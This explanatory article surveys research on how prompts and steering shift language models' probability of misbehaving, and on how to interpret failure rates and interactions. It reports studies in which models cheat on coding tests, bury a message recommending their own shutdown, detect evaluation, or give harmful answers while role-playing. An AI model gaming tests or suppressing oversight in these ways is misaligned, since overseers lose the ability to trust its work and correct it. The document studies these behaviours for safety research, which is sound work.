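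Their question about whether to take a certain $10 or one of two gambles has a band from −3 to 1. With a slope of 1, a system at 0 answers correctly about 90% of the time, and a system at 2, which is slightly too cautious, does so about 17% of the time. With a slope of 10, the system at 0 answers correctly more than 99.99% of the time, and the system at 2 does so about once in 42,000 tries.

As the slope grows without limit, the probability curve approaches a step at each end of the band. If θ lies inside the band, both *a*′(θ − *b*ₗ) and *a*′(*b*ᵤ − θ) grow toward infinity, so both σ terms approach 1. If θ lies outside, one of the two goes to minus infinity and its σ term approaches 0. Since *A* also approaches 1, the limiting probability is 1 inside the band, 0 outside it and 50% at its exact ends. A sure-fire disposition is therefore a graded one with an infinitely steep slope, and one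 formula could in principle describe both the oven and the chatbot. Romero and colleagues use the limiting case as a rule of thumb that a system should succeed on the questions whose band contains its propensity and fail on the rest.

The experiment can't measure the slope for real models, because the method assumes a slope and estimates only θ. It does show whether θ changes with the level the prompt requests. In 37 of the 48 pairings of a model with a propensity, the correlation between the requested and measured levels was 0.9 or higher.

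A high correlation over seven points doesn't show that instructions control a tendency smoothly. An imaginary model with only three states, one for all negative levels, one for zero and one for all positive levels, would have a correlation of 0.93. GPT-4o's preference for red or blue behaved a little like this, with a correlation of 0.96. Under the three middle prompts it measured 0.13, 0.24 and 0.17, so asking for a mild preference had no visible effect. The "strong" prompts moved it to −2.32 and 2.47, and the "absolute" ones only slightly farther. Ministral 3, a model from the French company Mistral, had a correlation of 0.99 on ultracrepidarianism and moved more gradually, through −1.61, −1.24, −0.60, −0.58, 0.37, 0.64 and 1.07.

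The prompts also contain graded rules. The +2 prompt for risk tells the model to take the safer option unless the risky one has a massive advantage, such as more than 200% of the safe option's expected value. A conventional program could follow such rules exactly, with no randomness, and its choices would still shift by degrees from one prompt to the next. The high correlations are therefore good evidence that models follow graded instructions, but weaker evidence that an instruction changes the chance of each answer rather than which answers the model always gives.

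Some models didn't follow the instructions. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, stayed below zero on ultracrepidarianism even when told to be as opinionated as possible. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that it either resisted the prompt or wasn't capable enough to follow it. Nvidia's Nemotron had a correlation of only 0.12 on extraversion, partly because it still scored 2.74, near the extraverted end of the scale, when given the most extreme prompt for introversion.

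The oddest result came from a small reasoning model in Alibaba's Qwen family. It scored 3.64 when told to have a strong preference for risk, almost the same as when told to avoid risk absolutely. This may be partly an artifact, since the method uses only which questions a model got right, not which wrong answers it chose. The same method once gave OpenAI's o1 a score of −13.68, with a standard error of 393. Still, a tester who tried only the two extreme prompts on the Qwen model would have found the expected difference and missed the reversal at an intermediate prompt.

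### Twelve factors at once

Both of these experiments change one instruction at a time, but a deployed assistant has many. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 features of a situation together. The team, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of. In one, an executive relies on the model to pick out important messages, and one message recommends shutting the model down. Burying that message counts as "unsanctioned behavior". The team collected 628,653 runs from 23 models.

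For every run, they drew the setting of each factor at random and independently of the others. Some factors were instructions, such as whether to act alone or consult a human, which had five versions ranging from "You Can Just Do Things" to a reminder to defer to people. Others were facts about the situation, such as whether the company planned to replace the model, or details that ought not to matter, such as the date. A logistic regression then estimated how much each setting raised or lowered the odds:

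log-odds of unsanctioned behavior = *b* + *c*₁(*F*₁) + … + *c*₁₂(*F*₁₂).

The number *b* is a starting level, which differs between models and workplaces, and each *c* is how much the setting of one factor raises or lowers that level. In the Bayesian version that Järviniemi and colleagues used, each *c* starts with a probability distribution centered on zero, which the data then shift and narrow. This gives an estimate with a range of uncertainty for each setting.

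The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and the company's, telling it not to act in ways people wouldn't approve of, and telling it how independently to act. When a goal or a conflict had a clear effect on a model in a particular workplace, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Rephrasing a user's request without changing its substance had almost no effect. This need not contradict Zhong and colleagues, who were surprised at how sensitive models are to the details of a prompt, because the strictest version of their prompt gives the model different instructions from the loosest one.

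The starting failure rates varied widely. GPT-5 never misbehaved in ten of the 11 workplaces, in 317 to 793 runs each, whatever the settings of the twelve factors. In the other, where it had to review automated security decisions and flag a mistaken one, it failed in 30% of 2,248 runs. Llama 3.3 failed in 7,107 of 7,118 runs of a task that involved checking other models' work for cheating, though many models failed that task because they didn't read all the files.

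A tendency to fail that varies by degree can produce the zeros, just as a program with no fault would. If the starting log-odds of failure are −8, an instruction that adds 2 multiplies the odds by more than seven but still leaves the probability at about 0.25%, so a few hundred runs could easily include no failures.

One result comes closer to a trigger. In a workplace where a user asks the model to send an email objecting to a purchase of computer chips, the Claude 4.5 models practically never failed to send it unless the model's goal conflicted with the company's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 53% of its runs overall. Since about three quarters of runs included a conflict, it must have failed in roughly 70% of those. The conflict was therefore nearly necessary for the failure but did not guarantee it. These failures may have been fairly innocent, because the models often held back the email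 to ask the user for clarification.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the rates. The researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behavior in the first versions of the workplaces, so they modified the workplaces until some appeared. For that reason, they put more weight on how the factors changed the rate than on the rate itself. The regression also assumes much of what a tester might want to learn from it, because it gives every run a probability of failure above 0 and below 1 and treats anything its factors can't predict as chance. If a model always failed with one set of files and never with another, a regression that left out the choice of files would give an intermediate probability for both.

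### Rates across inputs and rates within one input

o3's 33% cheating rate on ImpossibleBench is ambiguous in the same way as Vetter's two fragile objects. o3 would cheat on about 34 of 103 tasks if it had a one-in-three chance of cheating on each, or if it were certain to cheat on a third of them and never cheated on the rest. Most likely the truth is somewhere between these extremes, with a different probability for each task.

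Adding more tasks would make the 33% more precise but wouldn't help explain it. Broadwater (2026) points out in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* that, with only one trial, a model that happens to refuse a harmful request looks the same as one that would always refuse.

A second run of every task is enough to separate the extremes:

| Result of two runs | If every task has a one-in-three chance | If a third of tasks always fail |
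|---|---|---|
| Cheats both times | 11% of tasks | 33% of tasks |
| Cheats once | 44% of tasks | None |
| Never cheats | 44% of tasks | 67% of tasks |

The informative row is the middle one. If *p* is the probability of cheating on a particular task and *m* is the average of *p* over all tasks, then

*m*(1 − *m*) = variance of *p* between tasks + average of *p*(1 − *p*) within tasks.

The left side depends only on the overall rate, so that rate can't distinguish the two terms on the right. Two independent runs of a task disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so half the share of tasks whose two runs disagree estimates the term for chance within a task. If *m* is one third, the left side is 0.22. If the runs disagreed on 44% of tasks, chance within tasks would account for all of it. If they disagreed on 10%, chance would account for less than a quarter, and differences between tasks would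 account for the rest.

More runs are needed to find out how often o3 cheats on any one task. If it had a one-in-three chance of cheating on every task, only about two of the 103 tasks would show no cheating after ten runs each. If it instead always cheated on a third of the tasks and never on the rest, 69 would show no cheating no matter how many times they were run.

On SWE-bench, the strict wording lowered GPT-5's cheating rate by 12 percentage points. It may have made cheating somewhat less likely on all 349 tasks, or it may have stopped cheating completely on about 42 of them and had no effect on the rest. In the second case, someone working on one of those 42 tasks would regard the loose wording as a trigger, because GPT-5 would cheat every time with the loose wording and never with the strict wording.

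If a task fails only some of the time, by chance, a user who gets a bad result can try again, but a company that runs the task every day will eventually have a failure. With a one-in-three chance of failure on each run, ten runs will include at least one failure about 98% of the time. If certain tasks always fail, trying again is useless, but a tester can collect those tasks and look for what they have in common.

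### Running the same task again

Differences between tasks are certainly part of the explanation. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models three times on each of 20 coding tasks. On some tasks, many of the models tried to cheat. On two others, none did in 24 runs per task, which would be unlikely for a task with an average rate above about 12%. More models tended to try cheating on the harder tasks. Zhong and colleagues found the reverse, with more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks, so difficulty alone doesn't predict which tasks models will cheat on. In *BAITBENCH*, the rate was 82.5% for one family of tasks and 16.3% for another.

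Broadwater's experiments repeat each prompt many more times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), another paper on the same method, describes a first phase in which a model answered a set of safety and security prompts 100 times each at several temperatures. A response counted as a failure unless a judge labeled it safe and coherent. The failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.

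Broadwater takes the failures at temperature 0 as evidence that random unsafe behavior isn't caused only by high temperatures. But these rates pool all the prompts, so they have the same ambiguity as o3's 33%. Temperature 0 leaves so little randomness that a small group of prompts that fail on nearly every run could produce the whole 5.5%. The modest rise with temperature also fits this explanation, but only the rates for individual prompts could confirm it. Broadwater does report that failure probabilities varied substantially between prompts, and cites a 2025 study by Larsen in which models often switched between refusing and complying with the same harmful request.

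All these calculations treat repeated runs as independent, like coin tosses. Broadwater calls this a practical approximation, because runs on the same service may share conditions that make their results similar. Ten runs in one afternoon may therefore provide less information than ten runs spread over a month.

The most direct test of an instruction on a single task is also the smallest. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, a participant gave o3 a task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems from the evaluation organization METR. The task was to speed up the training of a model, and o3 cheated in all ten runs, as judged by another language model. Stating more clearly that o3 had to do the training and wasn't allowed to copy a reference model made no difference. When the participant then added the line "Any attempt on cheating will result in disqualification,"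 o3 cheated in three of ten runs.

The task and instructions stayed the same within each set of ten runs, so differences between tasks can't explain why o3 cheated in some runs with the warning and not in others. With the warning, the same input could lead to either result. o3 cheated in all ten runs without the warning and in three of ten with it. The warning almost certainly had an effect, since a gap that large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand if it had none. The size of the effect is much less certain. Three cheats in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and ten in ten with any rate above about 69%, so without the warning the failure may have been certain or merely common. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* also mentions signs that o3 detected it was being evaluated, so the warning may work differently in ordinary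 use.

Järviniemi and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale to check their regression. For a few pairs of models and workplaces, they reran a random subset of the configurations they had already tried until each had 30 runs. If a configuration fails in 15 of 30 runs, nobody can predict its next result from the settings. If it fails in all 30 or in none, the settings determine the outcome almost completely, and a good enough formula could predict it. They used the reruns to estimate how much of the variation in behavior was predictable in principle.

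Even after the researchers added details specific to each workplace, their regression captured only about half of the predictable part on average. The estimates are rough, and one came out above 100%. But they suggest that much of what the regression had treated as chance depended on the configuration, through details it left out or combinations of settings that its simple sum can't represent. For one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the researchers think the missing detail was which transcripts it received. The task was to review transcripts of other models' work, and a random number determined the selection. The selection had a large effect on whether the model reported the cheating in them, so the model would have looked more random than it was to anyone who hadn't recorded which transcripts it received.

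## How does an instruction change the probability inside the model?

Someone who can only observe a model's behavior needs many runs to distinguish chance from the effects of unrecorded details. Researchers who have the model's weights can instead compute the probability of each possible next token for one exact input, then see how an added instruction changes it. The last step of that computation converts the model's scores into probabilities along a smooth curve, but where the curve is steep, a modest change in the scores can look like a switch.

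### From text to scores to probabilities

A language model first converts each token of its input into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment to every list and adds it. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. Part of the adjustment comes from a step called attention, which brings in information from the lists of earlier tokens. Through attention, a system prompt at the start of a text can affect a word that the model produces many pages later.

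After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's list of numbers by a table of weights. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose a model can answer a question only with "Yes" or "No", and "Yes" has a score of 2 and "No" a score of 4. Since *e*² is about 7.4 and *e*⁴ about 54.6, the probability of "Yes" is 7.4/62, or about 12%. The difference between the scores, −2, is the log-odds of "Yes". If an added instruction raises the score of "Yes" by 2, the two answers become equally likely. Raising both scores by 2 would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the scores.

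An instruction changes the probability through the model's activations, since the weights stay the same. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures this effect directly by averaging, over 1,024 prompts, the change that an instruction causes in the activations just before the model begins its answer.

### The same push from different starting points

Adding 1 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the effect on the probability depends heavily on where it started:

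| Starting probability | After adding 1 to the log-odds | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.17 |
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 23% | 13 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 |

The slope of the curve at probability *p* is *p*(1−*p*), which is greatest at 50%. A push of 0.1 therefore raises the probability by about 2.5 percentage points if it starts at 50%, but by only about 0.1 percentage points if it starts at 1%.

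Boix-Adsera and Tessler point out in *Model Hypnosis* (2026) that a model already nearly certain of its answer can move a long way in log-odds and still usually give the same answer. So an instruction that seems useless when a model almost never fails could matter a great deal once something else raises the failure rate to nearly 50%.

### Traits as directions

A list of 4,096 numbers describes a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and changing the list moves the point in some direction. Moving a model's activations in certain directions makes the model express particular traits. In 2025, Chen and colleagues named these directions persona vectors.

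Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used a version of the same method in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. To find the direction for sycophancy, or agreeing with users whether or not they are right, they prompted a model for sycophantic text and for the opposite. Another model discarded any text that was incoherent or didn't show the intended trait. They then averaged the activations for each group and subtracted the opposite group's average from the sycophantic group's. Steering, which means adding a multiple of the result to the activations while the model writes, makes the model more sycophantic, or less so if the multiple is negative. This shows that the direction has a causal effect on the trait and isn't merely correlated with it.

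They repeated this at 17 points in the training of OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of its initial training on text, though the direction for humor had barely emerged by the end of that initial training. Directions from early in training still steered the finished model.

Ordinary system prompts also move activations along such directions. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes how Lu, Gallagher and colleagues wrote system prompts for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the activations of three models as they played each one. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The most important direction ran from fantastical characters to roles like evaluator and consultant, and the models' default assistant character was close to the evaluator and consultant end.

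Steering away from that end made the models more likely to take on a role completely. When a system prompt told Qwen 3 32B to be an economist and a user asked where it came from, it normally said Alibaba had developed it. With some steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

A model's position on this axis predicted its later behavior only moderately well. Lu and colleagues had Qwen 3 32B play a role and then asked it a harmful question. The correlation between its position during the role-play and its rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52. Angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers when playing demons, so a single direction can't capture everything that an instruction does.

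Traits also seem to vary by degrees along their directions. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) fits directions to continuous scores on the Big Five personality traits, whereas earlier methods only contrasted a trait's presence with its absence. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that in a simplified language model, the probability of a concept rises along an S-shaped curve as steering toward it gets stronger. They found mostly the same shape when they steered real models toward concepts such as joy, sampling 32 responses to each of 12 prompts at every strength.

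An S-shaped curve is a good description only over a limited range of steering strengths. When the steering was too strong, some of Taimeskhanov and colleagues' models produced strings of punctuation, and the mathematics implies that with extreme steering the output no longer depends on the prompt. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the expression of a trait peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while the responses became steadily less coherent.

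### The belief-dynamics model

If steering and prompting both shift log-odds, one formula might describe their combined effect. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) proposed one in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. Their prompts contained examples rather than instructions. Each example asked whether the model would say a statement and gave the answer that a particular kind of person would give. After enough examples, models tend to answer a new question of the same type in the same character, which is a case of in-context learning.

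The formula gives the log-odds that the model's next answer will fit the character:

log-odds = *a*·*m* + *b* + γ*N*^(1−α)

- *N* is the number of examples in the prompt.
- γ (gamma) is how much weight the examples carry.
- α (alpha) is how quickly further examples lose weight. At 0, they all count equally.
- *b* is the log-odds with no examples and no steering.
- *m* is the strength of the steering, which is negative when it pushes away from the character.
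- *a* is how much one unit of steering adds to the log-odds.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule for updating a probability with new evidence. The rule multiplies the starting odds of a hypothesis by how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, divided by how probable it would be if the hypothesis were false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Here the hypothesis is that the character's answers are the ones to give, *b* is the starting point, and the examples are the evidence. The "belief" in the title is the probability of this hypothesis, which the researchers measured from the model's scores for "Yes" and "No".

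Earlier experiments had found that each additional example adds less evidence than the one before, with the *n*th example contributing an amount roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α. The total evidence from *N* examples is then approximately proportional to *N*^(1−α), whereas it would be proportional to *N* if every example counted equally. When α is 0.5, the total grows with the square root of *N*, so the first example counts as much as the next three together, or the five after those.

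The steering term assumes that the log-odds depend linearly on how far the activations lie along the character's direction. Moving the activations *m* units in that direction then adds *a*·*m* to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains, so steering works like a change in *b*.

Bigelow and colleagues ran their main tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with five characters: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. They tested each character with 25 different numbers of examples, from 0 to 128, at 29 steering strengths. For each combination, they averaged the model's probability of giving the character's answer over 100 random series of examples. They then estimated *a*, *b*, γ and α from the results at most of the steering strengths and predicted the results at the rest. The correlation between predicted and measured results averaged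 0.98.

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover, the number of examples at which the character's answer becomes more likely than not:

*N*\* = [−(*a*·*m* + *b*)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

The correlation between the predicted and measured crossovers was 0.97. This is a harder test than the first, where many of the measured probabilities were so close to 1 that almost any S-shaped curve would fit them. Neither test involved predicting a new character, since the researchers estimated the four constants separately for each one.

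They did the same for several other models and tasks:

| Model or task | Correlation for probabilities | Correlation for crossovers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, five characters | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, same characters | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B, same characters | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 | Not given |
| Traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science | 0.87 | Not given |
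| Financial news with the positive, neutral and negative labels swapped around | 0.96 | Not given |

The larger Llama model needed only a few examples to adopt a character. The label-swapping task took many more examples than adopting a character did. The formula can represent such differences with different constants.

### How a smooth curve can look like a switch

Imagine a harmless character, a keen gardener, with *b* = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Each example answers a question as a gardener would, perhaps by agreeing that planting bulbs is the best use of a free weekend. Without steering, the log-odds of a gardener's answer to the next question are √*N* − 4. The last column of this table adds 1 to them:

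| Examples | Log-odds | Probability | Probability with an added shift of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 27% |
| 9 | −1 | 27% | 50% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 73% |
| 36 | 2 | 88% | 95% |
| 64 | 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% |

The shift moves the crossover from 16 examples to 9. It is the same size in every row, but it raises the probability by 23 percentage points at 16 examples and by only about one at 64.

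A tester who tried only 0 and 64 examples would find that the gardener almost never appeared in the first case and almost always did in the second. No single example made the difference. The sixteenth brings the probability to 50%, but it adds only 0.13 to the log-odds, less than any of the fifteen before it.

Larger constants make the change more abrupt. With *b* = −20 and γ = 5, the crossover is still at 16 examples, but the probability rises from 0.7% at 9 examples to 99.3% at 25. The curve is as smooth as the first, and each example still adds a small amount. Bigelow and colleagues found similarly narrow boundaries when they mapped their measurements by number of examples and steering strength. Near a boundary, a slight change in either could greatly change the model's behavior.

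The way the software picks tokens can turn a gradual change in probability into an abrupt change in output. With 12 examples, the gardener's answer has a probability of 37%, so at a temperature close to zero the software nearly always picks the other answer. The added shift raises the probability to 61%, so the software then nearly always picks the gardener's. Someone who saw only the outputs would conclude that the shift had triggered the gardener, although it raised the probability by only about 24 percentage points.

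### Averages and individual prompts

Bigelow and colleagues measured smooth curves, but the model could still be switching abruptly within each series of examples. They fitted their formula to averages over 100 series, and 100 abrupt steps at different places can average out to a smooth curve. A single cheating rate that covers many programming tasks is ambiguous in the same way.

Boix-Adsera and Tessler avoided this by calculating the log-odds for each prompt separately. They put irrelevant text, such as a list of ten animals, before a question such as whether the model preferred the number 5 or 7. For each combination of model, type of text and question, they measured 12,000 random prompts and fitted a sum with a separate term for each piece of text. They tested 16 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The sum explained about 75% of the variation in log-odds among new prompts in the median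 case, and between 54% and 93% in most cases. This shows that pieces of text have graded, roughly additive effects within individual prompts, and that the pattern isn't just a product of averaging.

They also reworded the sentence around the animal list in 15 ways for two models. This raised or lowered the log-odds for all the lists by about the same amount and left the effects of the individual animals almost unchanged.

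Small effects like these can add up to near certainty, even in recent models that reason before they answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose 5 in 99% of runs after one list of animals and in 1% after another. As with the gardening examples, no single animal has to act as the trigger.

### From examples to ordinary instructions

The belief-dynamics formula has no term for an instruction such as "don't shape the code to pass the tests". One could treat the instruction as a change in *b* or as a strong piece of evidence, but Bigelow and colleagues didn't test either idea. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used seven-level system prompts that moved most models' measured propensities in the requested direction, but they didn't measure the log-odds of individual answers.

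Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, kept the model and the input fixed and changed only the instruction. In one task, the model had to decide whether one sentence supported another, contradicted it or did neither, and the instruction emphasized one of these possibilities. The wording measurably changed the models' judgments. Their main measure is the change in how often a model picks each answer, so we can't tell from it whether the effects of two instructions would add up.

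*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) provides better evidence on that point. The researchers calculated the log probability that each of many models gave to each response in a fixed set of prompts and responses. They then added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts, repeated each prompt twice, or did both. The effect of doing both was approximately the sum of the separate effects. Log probabilities are nearly equal to log-odds for long responses, because the exact wording of a long response is always very improbable.

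Ordinary prose is also less regular than a list of similar examples. In a follow-up paper, *Stories in Space* (2026), Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues had a model read stories and rate their happiness, sadness and other emotions after every sentence. The happiness rating fell when a character dropped into a hole and recovered when he rescued the creatures trapped below. The researchers could still predict the ratings from the model's activations with a simple linear formula. But one sentence may change a rating far more than another, so counting sentences, as the belief-dynamics model counts examples, wouldn't predict the ratings well. A system prompt is more like a story than a list of examples, since one of its sentences may matter more than all the others.

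Most failures also take more than one token. Suppose a coding assistant reaches 20 points in a program where it could begin to write a special exception for a flawed test, and the probability at each is 1%. If the points are independent, it will cheat in about 18% of runs. An instruction that lowers the log-odds by 2.3 at every point reduces each probability to 0.1% and the share of runs with cheating to about 2%. But an instruction probably doesn't have the same effect at every point. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) imitates prompting by varying the strength of steering from token to token, whereas most earlier methods applied the same strength throughout.

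There are other reasons to be cautious about the belief-dynamics model. It fitted four language models, but all four date from 2024 and three had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Steering had no clear effect on another small model, Microsoft's phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that phi-4-mini may represent the concepts nonlinearly or not at all, or that their method may have failed to find the right direction. Very strong steering pushed the probabilities toward 50% even after many examples, which the formula doesn't predict. The formula also allows only two alternatives, but a coding assistant may cheat, attempt an honest solution, or stop and report the flawed test.

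The assumption that steering adds the same amount regardless of the prompt is doubtful for individual inputs. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that a direction that works on some inputs can have a weaker effect, no effect, or the opposite effect on others. An instruction to play a character can also change what activates a direction. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a direction Gilg and colleagues found that indicates how much a model favors a task. In the default assistant, this direction was strongly active for creative writing and only weakly active for writing a phishing email. When the model played an evil character, the direction became strongly active for phishing.

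Even in the animal lists, the effects were not perfectly additive. Boix-Adsera and Tessler allowed two possible animals in each of ten positions and measured all 1,024 lists, then repeated this with 15 other sets of animals. On average, the separate effects of the animals accounted for 87% of the variation in Qwen 2.5 7B's log-odds, and the other 13% depended on which animals appeared together.

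## When failure is a probability, what counts as an interaction between two instructions?

In the experiment with lists of animals, about 13% of the variation in one model's log-odds depended on which animals appeared together. A statistician would call that part an interaction. Software testers use the word for a set of settings that must all be present for a program to fail. The two definitions give the same answer for the microwave oven but can give different answers for a language model.

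### Needing both settings, or departing from a sum

For a tester, High power and 20 minutes interact because the oven fails when both are present and works when either is missing. For a statistician, two factors interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. If *p*₀₀ is the failure rate with neither factor, *p*₁₀ and *p*₀₁ the rates with only one, and *p*₁₁ the rate with both, the interaction in probability is

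*p*₁₁ − *p*₁₀ − *p*₀₁ + *p*₀₀.

The oven's rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the formula gives 1, and both specialists would report an interaction. But suppose a program crashes whenever compression or encryption is on. Its rates are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the formula gives −1, because turning on both does no more harm than turning on one. The statistician would still report an interaction, but the tester would report two separate triggers and no interaction, because either setting causes the crash on its own.

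So the definitions can conflict even for a program with no randomness. With a language model, the tester's definition doesn't apply until someone decides how high a failure rate counts as failing. The statistician's definition applies immediately, but whether two instructions interact under it depends on the scale used to add their effects.

### One set of failure rates on three scales

Suppose a coding assistant cheats in 2% of runs with its basic system prompt. Adding either an instruction to finish quickly or an instruction to pass every test, but not both, raises the rate to 10%. If the two instructions don't interact, how often would we expect the assistant to cheat when it gets both?

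In percentage points, each instruction adds 8 to the failure rate, so together they should raise it from 2% to 18%. On the log-odds scale, each instruction moves the odds from 1/49 to 1/9, which multiplies them by 49/9, or about 5.4. Doing that twice gives odds of 49/81, which is a failure rate of 37.7%. On the risk ratio scale, where one failure rate is divided by another, each instruction multiplies the rate by 5, so together they should raise it to 50%.

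| Scale | Effect of each instruction alone | Rate with both, if no interaction | If the observed rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | Adds 8 points | 18% | More than expected |
| Log-odds | Multiplies the odds by 5.4 | 37.7% | Less than expected |
| Risk ratio | Multiplies the rate by 5 | 50% | Less than expected |

If the assistant actually cheats in 30% of runs, the instructions reinforce each other on the first scale (synergy) and weaken each other on the other two (antagonism). Both results are correct. When each instruction has some effect, the percentage-point and risk-ratio predictions always differ, so finding no interaction on one of those scales guarantees an interaction on the other.

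With risk ratios, the predicted result of combining two instructions also depends on whether the tester counts failures or successes. Each instruction lowers the rate of honest runs from 98% to 90%. Applying that ratio twice gives 82.7% honest runs and 17.3% cheating, compared with 50% cheating when the tester multiplies the cheating rates. Log-odds avoid this problem because the log-odds of success are the log-odds of failure with the sign reversed.

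### Interactions that disappear on another scale

Psychologists ran into this problem decades ago. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) imagined a memory experiment in which people try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. Recall falls further in one condition, but this doesn't necessarily mean that people forget faster in that condition. The experiment measures the probability of a correct answer, and nobody knows exactly how that relates to the quality of the information in memory. Loftus drew four plausible curves for the relationship, of which two preserved the interaction, one removed it and one reversed it.

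An interaction is removable if some rescaling that keeps all the rates in the same order makes the effects add up exactly. The cheating assistant's interaction is removable because we can rescale the rates with any rising curve that takes 2% to 0, 10% to 1 and 30% to 2. On the new scale, each instruction adds 1 and the two together add 2.

*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an example that it credits to Loftus. On a 100-kilometer drive, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, even though both are increases of 10 km/h. Whether the starting speed interacts with the increase depends on whether one measures speed or time.

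Some interactions remain under every such rescaling. Suppose the assistant cheated in only 5% of runs when given both instructions. The instruction to pass every test would then raise the rate from 2% to 10% on its own, but lower it from 10% to 5% when the assistant also had to finish quickly. A rescaling that preserves order can't turn a rise and a fall into the same change. Psychologists call this a crossover interaction.

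If the rate with both instructions were exactly 10%, the second instruction would have no effect when the first is present. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such cases borderline because they depend on two rates being exactly equal. This is hard to establish from data, especially when nearly every run passes or nearly every run fails, because small differences are then difficult to detect.

When each instruction comes in three strengths, an interaction can survive rescaling without any crossover. Loftus gives a hypothetical table of nine probabilities, which could just as well be failure rates:

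| | Mild A | Medium A | Strong A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild B | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Medium B | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Strong B | 50% | 70% | 90% |

Making either instruction stronger always raises the rate, so there is no crossover. Suppose the effects add on some scale. Then strong B plus medium A must exceed medium B plus strong A, because 70% is more than 65%. Likewise, medium B plus mild A must exceed mild B plus medium A, because 45% is more than 35%. Adding these two inequalities and canceling the shared terms shows that strong B plus mild A must exceed mild B plus strong A. But the table has 50% for the former and 55% for the latter, so no such scale exists. Loftus calls this test double cancellation.

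Most published interactions are less robust. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined all 66 significant interactions between two two-level factors in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*, and judged only four to be nonremovable. They had to classify 31 of the 66 by eye, because the articles didn't report all the necessary comparisons. Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* lists yes-or-no outcomes and scales with a floor or ceiling among the situations where removable interactions cause trouble, and failure rates have both features.

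### Reasons for choosing each scale

Percentage points are the natural choice for someone who wants to prevent harm. Suppose a company can remove the instruction to pass every test from 1,000 runs. If those runs don't also tell the assistant to finish quickly, removing it lowers the cheating rate from 10% to 2% and prevents 80 failures. If they do, and the rate with both instructions is 30%, removing it lowers the rate to 10% and prevents 200. Yet the instruction multiplies the odds of cheating by 5.4 in the first case and only 3.9 in the second, so a manager who compared odds would start with the runs where removing it prevents fewer failures.

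Medical researchers have long made this argument. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction* (Thompson and Zhao, 2020) cites the STROBE statement, a set of guidelines for reporting medical studies, which describes a consensus that the additive scale suits public health and clinical decisions better than the multiplicative scale. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) discusses the arguments for both scales.

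Someone who wants to understand the mechanism needs a different reason for choosing a scale. Loftus argued that the probability of a response matters only as evidence about an underlying process. If two instructions each shift a model's scores for the next token, log-odds are a sensible scale, at least for a single choice between two tokens. If each instruction instead opens an independent route to cheating, the assistant is honest only when it avoids every route. The probabilities of honesty then multiply, and the expected rate with both instructions is 17.3%, the same figure that came from counting successes. A researcher who already knows the mechanism can therefore choose the right scale, but it is much harder to choose a scale first and infer the mechanism from whether an interaction appears.

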